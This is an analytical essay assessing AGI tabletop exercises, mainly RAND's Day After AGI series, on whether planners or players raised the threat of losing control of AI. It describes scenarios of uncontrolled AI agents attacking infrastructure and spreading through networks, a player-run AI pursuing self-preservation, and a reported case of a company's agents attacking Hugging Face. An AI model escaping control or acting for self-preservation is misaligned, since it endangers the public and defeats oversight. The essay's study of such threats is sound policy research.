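There is little evidence that either exercise was part of a defense ministry's own work. Adler's group included people with national security experience, but he doesn't identify any as serving officials, and another participant played the president. The encyclopedia entry *AI Futures Project* says participants in the project's exercises came from academia, technology and public policy. The last category could include officials, but it could equally mean people at think tanks. Confidentiality makes it hard to find out.

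Some sessions were clearly held well outside any ministry. The Montréal one took place in a community space that members pay for, and another group adapted the exercise to explore what AGI might mean for animals. These sessions show that the format is easy to adapt to new settings and subjects, but they are not evidence that defense planners have used it.

The record of who played Intelligence Rising is better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list think tanks, university courses, AI companies, insurers, student groups and training courses among the players. They name no ministry or armed force, though they class three games as "other". Another five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and members of that movement are generally very interested in AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most participants worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so.

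In March 2025, the game's co-creator Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*) that he would like people in Washington to play it, especially members of the Trump administration. He wanted officials to see coordination on AI as a national security concern.

These are therefore civilian exercises about defense problems. A ministry could borrow them cheaply, since an afternoon and a facilitator are enough.

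### Who introduced the threat, and when

The organisers of the AI Futures exercise introduced the threat by having someone play the AI and including misaligned goals among those it could be assigned. Players still came up with much of what followed. Adler's character was assigned the goal of self-preservation by a dice roll, but he chose its plans. Participants in the China session worked out for themselves why a cautious government that was behind couldn't get a deal.

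Defense analysts already knew of the general threat when Adler played. RAND had listed AI as a possible independent actor in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out. The bargaining problem adds more to what they knew, because the two sessions suggest that a government's ability to prevent a loss of control may depend on whether it is ahead. Two games can't establish this, but a defense staff could test it by replaying the scenario with different teams.

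The problem would have existed in both sessions without China, because the AI's goals came from the draw, not from Beijing. In the second session, China was the government most worried about losing control. Rivalry mattered because it prevented an agreement and gave the AI conflicts to exploit.

The threat in Intelligence Rising also came from its designers, who built it into the game through the safety dice. Left to themselves, players mostly discussed privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the early turns, especially in games played before ChatGPT's release. They turned to catastrophic risks later, as the AI in the game became more advanced. Many of these players already knew the field, and a group less familiar with it, such as logistics officers, might have taken longer.

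The timing of Intelligence Rising is more impressive. Its 43 games began in September 2020, before even the brief mention of runaway AI in *Global Trends 2040*. The game already included AGI as a system that pursues goals, and everyone's survival depended on that system being safe. It was ahead of published defense analysis, but not of AI researchers, whose circles many of the players came from.

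Even without China, the threat of losing control of an AI system would remain, because an American company could still deploy an unsafe one, perhaps while racing another American company. But the facilitators' twelve groups of recurring patterns almost all concern what governments and companies do, such as stealing research, forming blocs or fighting over chips. None describes what a misaligned system did after escaping human control, because nobody had played one.

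## RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which designers write the crisis

Officials facing an AI crisis may not know at first that AI caused it. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as senior American officials who must advise the president on an emergency. The designers write the emergency and its cause in advance, and sometimes reveal the cause only halfway through.

RAND used the "Day After" method long before applying it to AI. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a version about attacks on information systems during a conflict between Iran and the United States, with Saudi Arabia under threat. RAND ran it six times between January and June 1995 and refined its ideas after each run. Earlier versions dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons.

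### Two hours as the Principals Committee

In the standard version, 10 to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Someone playing the Treasury secretary, for example, should speak for the Treasury's interests but needn't imitate the current secretary.

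The meeting goes like this:

1. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, using fictional intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions.
2. The players discuss what the crisis means, consider options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend a response.
3. The story moves on, usually for the worse, and the players hear a second briefing and discuss what to do now.
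4. The players look back at the advice they gave in the first turn. In some sessions they also backcast, discussing what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.

Note-takers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs, looking for the questions that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished someone had written.

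The stories take place only 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume the rest of the world has barely changed. Officials therefore can't dismiss the scenario as a problem for their successors, as some French officials did with stories set between 2030 and 2060.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) makes RAND's case for this approach. It argues that AGI's effects could be very large but are so uncertain that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. Policy will more probably develop through crises, so it makes sense to prepare for them. Governments often do work this way, but the approach means that every exercise starts after something has already gone wrong, and players may spend the whole two hours on the response.

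According to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios by October 2025, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per exercise, that is about 13 people in each. A later, undated page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, gives the total as "hundreds".

RAND has since published reports on larger batches of games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, for example, covers 17. Adding up the batches would overstate the total, because at least one scenario, Business and Civil Society, appears in two of the reports.

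These are tabletop exercises in which the players represent their own government. They are not red cells in either sense of the term, because no one imitates an enemy or is assigned to attack an existing plan or forecast.

RAND's exercises are still the best public evidence on whether it occurs to officials that people could lose control of AI. Any CIA Red Cell memos on AI remain secret, Pentagon staff who held premortems kept no notes, and the AI Futures Project has published no tally of its sessions. RAND ran the same scenarios repeatedly with different people, including serving officials, and published summaries of the story and the players' reactions, so an outsider can at least try to separate what the designers put in from what the players thought of.

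### Who played Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run had different players.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
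| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

About two-thirds of the players were analysts, some from the organisation that designed the exercise. The third group was mostly junior analysts, and only the fourth consisted entirely of people who had worked in government.

RAND invited officials from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. Most of the serving officials were civil servants, though several were military. The former officials included deputy secretaries from more than one administration.

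RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from other national security agencies and people who had shown an interest in AI. This was a sensible way to choose players for an exercise on AGI, but they had probably heard more about AI risks than the average official who would attend a real crisis meeting.

### The attack and its cause

The scenario opens with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. Someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody can say who is behind them. The players have to decide how to respond, how to prevent another attack, and how to handle the uncertainty about who is responsible.

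A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Nobody controls them or knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

The designers, Smith and colleagues, say they wanted to study both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, since a rogue AI would probably act first through computer networks. They emphasised loss of control because people often describe its possible effects as very large, although nobody knows how it might happen.

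This is loss of control even in the strict, catastrophic sense. It is less clear that the agents are misaligned, because the published story doesn't explain their motives, who built them, or how they got loose. They might have developed aims their builders never intended, or still be following a terrorist's instructions long after he lost the ability to call them back.

### Why the culprit mattered so much

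All four groups discussed who had most likely carried out the attack. RAND's analysts put this first among the issues on which decisions depended, under the heading "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC [Chinese] Involvement?"

Players wanted very different things depending on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Part that China would play |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
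| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly so that the agent can't spread | Essential partner |

The United States can't easily do the first and the last together. Suppose American warships are moving towards the Taiwan Strait when Washington asks Beijing to disconnect its largest data centres. A Chinese general would have good reason to think the Americans were trying to weaken China before attacking it. Beijing would probably refuse, and the agents would keep spreading through Chinese networks.

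A committee that acted on the most likely explanation could therefore make a bad mistake. Suppose its members think there is a 70 per cent chance that China did it and a 30 per cent chance that a rogue AI did. They judge that mobilising against China would do 10 units of harm if an AI was responsible, because it could start a war and would ruin any chance of cooperation. Cooperating with China would do 3 units of harm if China was responsible, because it would give Beijing a few more days to prepare.

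The expected harm is 3 from mobilising (0.3 × 10) and 2.1 from cooperating (0.7 × 3). On these invented numbers, the committee should start by cooperating even though it thinks China is probably guilty. If the harm from wrongly trusting China were 5 instead of 3, the expected harm from cooperating would rise to 3.5, and mobilising would be the better choice. So the committee needs to discuss how bad each mistake would be as well as who the most likely culprit is.

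Players mostly wanted to find the culprit faster, and members of every group suggested that the government invest in rapid analysis and attribution of AI-enabled cyberattacks. This would help, but the agents can spread while investigators work. Identifying the culprit takes a week in the story, and OpenAI took about that long after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

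Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, cutting off data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The name makes these measures sound a little better than they are. Cutting off a data centre can interrupt hospitals and banks, and players wanted estimates of the economic and social damage their emergency measures would do. Beijing might also interpret a sudden effort to protect American military communications as a sign of war. But the measures would help somewhat whichever suspect was responsible, and they would reduce China's willingness to cooperate much less than a mobilisation would.

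Players favoured more aggressive action because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. That could be dangerous when the leading suspect is a nuclear power, and it gives the committee another reason to have the milder options ready.

### Did anyone suspect an uncontrolled AI before hearing the answer?

Players discussed a rogue AI as one of the suspects. If a logistics official suggested it in the first turn without any hint, that would be good evidence that the danger had entered ordinary defense thinking. Smith and colleagues don't clearly report that any group raised it unprompted. They describe the disagreements over culprits by combining what players said across the four runs, and they don't record who first mentioned an uncontrolled AI or whether the second briefing had already revealed it.

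Even an early mention would be weaker evidence than it seems. According to RAND's synopsis, the government in the first turn is already considering whether to shut down digital systems "to contain AI agents". If the briefing used similar words, the players knew that AI agents were involved and only had to ask whether anyone controlled them. In any case, they knew the exercise was about AI crises.

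The same caution applies to the players' questions about China. In the synopsis, the government weighs military options against "implicated state actors", so the designers had put states under suspicion as well. Players faced an attack with several possible culprits and reasonably asked about the most powerful one. The published record doesn't support the claim that officials faced a rogue AI and considered only China.

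A better test would change one detail of the first briefing at a time. Some groups could get a version that left out AI agents, and others a version that left out foreign states. If groups still asked about China when no state was under suspicion, that would suggest they ask out of habit. They might also be overlooking the possibility of an uncontrolled AI if nobody asked about it unless the briefing mentioned agents.

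### What players wanted once they knew

After the second briefing, every group wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. These weapons would probably also disable much of what the defenders needed.

Some players wanted to understand the agents' motives so they could communicate with them, while others wanted to capture copies of the model to study. Many pointed out that most people who can do this work are at AI companies, so the government would need its own experts or a way to borrow theirs quickly.

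Players in every group doubted that the government could order a large-scale shutdown, because private companies own most of the systems and many robots come from abroad. They also had no good list of which systems to unplug first, so they started with the critical infrastructure sectors defined by the Department of Homeland Security. Those sectors cover much of the economy, so they are a poor guide to what an official should switch off in the next hour.

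One group noticed that the agents would probably have got into the world's telecommunications networks, so officials couldn't trust the phones and messages they would use to organise a response. This problem affects almost every other recommendation. A government that planned to call the AI companies, its allies and Beijing would need to arrange other ways to reach them in advance. RAND's description of the scenario doesn't mention this problem, so the group seems to have worked it out for itself.

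Two groups discussed the public's role. Some players wanted citizens to help, perhaps by destroying robots that might be dangerous. Others objected that people might smash equipment the country needed to recover. Neither group agreed on what civilians should do, although both wanted plans for instructing them.

Every group thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against the agents. Players wanted a back channel to Beijing that the two governments had already used to discuss the problem, because there would be little time to build trust during a crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of America's weakness. Both wishes are sensible, but the same few officials might have to reassure Beijing and threaten it on the same day.

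At least some players in each group also wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis, because defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. They may be right, but a government that had just lost control of one set of agents would need a reason to trust the next set, which might share the same fault.

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that came out of the four runs. These cover shutdowns, investigation, counterattacks, communications, backups and diplomacy. None concerns what an AI company should do before releasing an agent, such as testing it for misalignment or limiting its access to other computers.

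The format explains much of this, because the designers asked how the government should respond. But two groups did some backcasting, and Smith and colleagues describe the part about fitting shutdown switches to networked products. Players worried about security and civil rights, and some thought the switches would have to be physical, since an electronic command might not work on a compromised machine. A switch on a robot could save lives in Los Angeles, but it wouldn't stop the agents from escaping.

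The backcasting would be more useful with more time and a narrower question. A group could start with the agents taking over a factory and work backwards until it reached a decision that someone in government or at a company could still change. That would bring the exercise closer to a premortem, and players might well work back as far as the testing laboratory.

### Two Moonshots, which starts with a race

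*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. In the first turn, the designers have American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims to have crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for the government's direct support.

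Many of the recommendations fit this state-rivalry framing. Players often advocated investing more money and relaxing energy regulations so that American companies could move faster. They also considered giving those companies sensitive or even classified data.

But players questioned the premises of the race. They wanted to know whether the technical claims were true, both the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. A contrarian team should put these questions to a planner who takes that advantage for granted, and here ordinary participants raised them in a discussion.

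Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. How much time players thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI. Two officials could disagree about whether to rush just because one thought the company had built AGI and the other thought it had built an AI that was very good at programming.

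Players also disagreed about safety. Some worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity, and recommended slowing China down or speeding America up. Others emphasised safety risks and were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

The story, as RAND summarises it, includes a rival's programme and a company's claim but no AI that misbehaves. Some players still thought safety was important enough to change national strategy. This is the best evidence in RAND's series that players can bring up dangers from AI itself even when the designers have written a crisis about a race.

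This doesn't show that anyone raised misalignment unprompted. "Threats to humanity" could mean an AI that escapes control, engineered diseases, or a war over AGI. Predd and colleagues don't say in their summary how many players took this position or what jobs they held. The designers also gave players prepared courses of action, and if one of these was an agreement with China, it may have prompted some players to think of reasons for one.

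Even so, Two Moonshots suggests that a tabletop exercise gives players more freedom than the CSIS games in which the rival's AI existed only in a briefing and a fixed script. A player who doubts the premise can object, and the rest of the committee has to answer.

### Viral Uplift, Cyber Surprise and the other scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, and a pandemic follows. Several governments and other groups then race to get similar weapons.

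In this exercise, people lose control of the virus, but the AI does what its users want. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also argued about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them completely, and whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

RAND's summary doesn't list misalignment among the issues that decided players' recommendations. This is unsurprising, since the players had a pandemic to deal with and the designers had told them where the virus came from. Even with 119 participants, an exercise that produces many good ideas about a pandemic can still reveal little about misalignment.

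Cyber Surprise is one of five scenarios that RAND groups under loss of control. The other four are Remote Control, European Energy, Business and Civil Society, and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines observations from 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026.

RAND's designers have repeatedly made loss of control a theme, both in Robot Insurgency and in other scenarios, including some whose titles suggest they are about energy or business. Because RAND chose the theme, the number of games is evidence of the organisation's interest in the danger, not of how often players think of it themselves.

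State rivalry also remained part of the series. The seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* took place between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and worries about AI safety, and the crisis then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

In this scenario, concern about AI safety is therefore a weakness that an enemy can exploit. Players concluded that the campaign worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. RAND sensibly recommends that the companies make credible safety commitments. But an official who remembered only the Chinese campaign might treat anyone who warned about a misaligned model as a possible victim of foreign propaganda.

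As in the Robot Insurgency exercise, players were slow to work out who was responsible, although this time it really was China. They had trouble telling protest from foreign influence, and a computer intrusion from the start of a physical attack. A staff that learned from only one of the two exercises might become too quick to blame China or too quick to excuse it.

China came up even in discussions of the economy. In the 26 games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players worried that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could cause the United States to lose economic and political ground. They also repeatedly raised the power of AI companies, fearing that a few firms could resist oversight and capture the political process. People debating whether foreign states or rogue AI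 pose the greater threat can easily miss this one.

### A simulation that starts with loss of control

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a simulation that put the two dangers in the opposite order from Robot Insurgency. It ran alongside a technology symposium at Johns Hopkins University's international affairs school in Washington.

*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an exercise in which players first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a leading AI laboratory. They then faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had developed AGI. Some players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented foreign governments, including China's.

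The organisers again supplied the threat. They had also discussed AI misuse, system failures and cybersecurity with the players beforehand, so no player had to come up with the idea of a malfunctioning AI unprompted.

The order of events may still affect what players do with the idea. A group whose scenario begins with a laboratory losing control of its model may treat signs of foreign interference as a distraction, or it may decide with some relief that China was behind everything and stop asking about the model. The Institute for Security and Technology doesn't report which of these its players did, but it says they had trouble verifying intelligence and choosing a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

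A researcher could compare the two orders by giving the same evidence to different groups, with the laboratory incident first for half and the foreign interference first for the rest. If the groups usually kept favouring the first suspect, a real committee would have reason to worry about whose report reached it first. An intelligence agency watching Beijing might report within hours, while an AI company might take days to admit that its model was missing.

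### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The European exercises dropped the rival state but still didn't make the AI an actor. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions, one each with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila organised them.

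Fifteen to twenty officials in each session played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with equal abilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

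The organisers based the exercises on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which discusses loss of control, but they chose criminal misuse as the danger instead. This choice may have suited officials who already dealt with cybercrime, and it let them discuss what governments can do about models that anyone can copy.

The government's own interests caused much of the difficulty. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that ministers had backed a dangerous product and giving up some of the value of a national asset. Officials had no independent way to measure the model's risks and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Players spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one.

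Shamir and colleagues do not list uncontrolled AI among the main subjects of discussion, but some of the officials' priorities would help address it. Government experts who could test FlowGPT for misuse might also be able to test it for misalignment, and an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis could cover agents that ignore their operators. Someone would have to specify those purposes, or the experts might spend all their time looking for criminal misuse.

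### How much weight the results can bear

Fifty people played Robot Insurgency in four groups. Opinions within a group were not independent, because once one person at the table suggests China, everyone else has heard it. For many purposes, the exercise therefore produced only four observations, one per group.

If only half of all similar groups would discuss Chinese involvement, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four groups did. The result is therefore good evidence that such discussion is common among the sort of people RAND invited, but not that it is nearly universal. The designers also slightly changed the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups didn't face exactly the same problem.

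RAND's analysts interpreted the discussions themselves. Note-takers recorded both what players asked for and what their discussion implied would be useful. If a player complains that nobody can tell whose agents these are, an analyst may record a need for a "means to reliably attribute" agents. That is a fair interpretation, but the player might have wanted to ask the companies whose they were. Outsiders can't check these interpretations without transcripts.

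Smith and colleagues help readers by often saying whether an idea came up in one group, two groups or all four. An idea raised in all four can't be peculiar to officials or to junior analysts, because run 3 had only one current or former official and run 4 was made up entirely of them. When an idea came up in two exercises, readers would need to know which two to rule this out.

Donors to the Robot Insurgency work included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long supported research on dangers from AI, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has given heavily to the same field. RAND started the work on its own initiative, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says that donors have no influence over research findings or recommendations.

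That statement covers findings, but donors can also influence which subjects get studied. Philanthropists who worry about AI takeover are more likely to fund a centre that studies AGI crises than one that studies shipbuilding, and that centre will write more scenarios about AGI crises. The donors' interests are therefore a reason not to treat the number of loss-of-control games as a sign of how likely loss of control is.

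RAND's donors are a much weaker reason to doubt what players said. The analysts began their list of issues with a question about China and reported that many Two Moonshots players wanted to speed up American AI. Both choices would be unlikely if donors had pushed the reports towards fear of rogue AI. RAND says it funded the Societal Warfare and economic games from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts.

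### Who raised the threats, and what was new

The three questions for judging an exercise give different answers for different scenarios.

| Exercise | Threat the designers supplied | Had defense analysis already covered it? | Would it remain without the rival state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Uncontrolled AI agents | Yes, in RAND's five problems of February 2025 | Yes |
| Two Moonshots | A Chinese race to AGI and an American company's claim to have reached it | Yes, a congressional commission had made the race its top concern in 2024 | The race would go, but the company's claim would remain |
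| Viral Uplift | A virus created with AI's help | Yes, the National Security Commission had warned of such pathogens in 2021 | The accident would remain |
| Institute for Security and Technology | A possible loss of control, then foreign interference and Chinese AGI | Yes, as separate dangers | It depends on what caused the incident |
| European exercises | Criminals using a government-backed model | Yes, misuse of AI for cyberattacks was familiar | Yes, since no rival state caused it |

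RAND's exercises partly dramatized its own earlier analysis. Joel Predd and Jim Mitre wrote the paper on AGI's five problems, and Predd also co-wrote the reports on Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots.

RAND's paper had listed an AI that acts independently and a war caused by the race for AGI as separate problems, but Robot Insurgency suggests how they might interact. Smith and colleagues report only that players saw the responses to China and to a rogue AI as mutually exclusive, but this dilemma implies an escaped AI could also lead to a war. A government that wrongly blamed China for the AI's attack might start one and lose the partner it most needed to contain the AI.

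That danger depends on rivalry with China. Without China in the scenario, the AI agents would still be loose, but the committee would have one fewer suspect and no reason to send warships to the Taiwan Strait. A defense staff could therefore combine state rivalry and loss of control in one exercise, as long as nobody reveals the cause too early.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly or giving them better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the original four could show whether faster attribution leads to better decisions, since players might identify the agents on the first day and still not know how to stop them.
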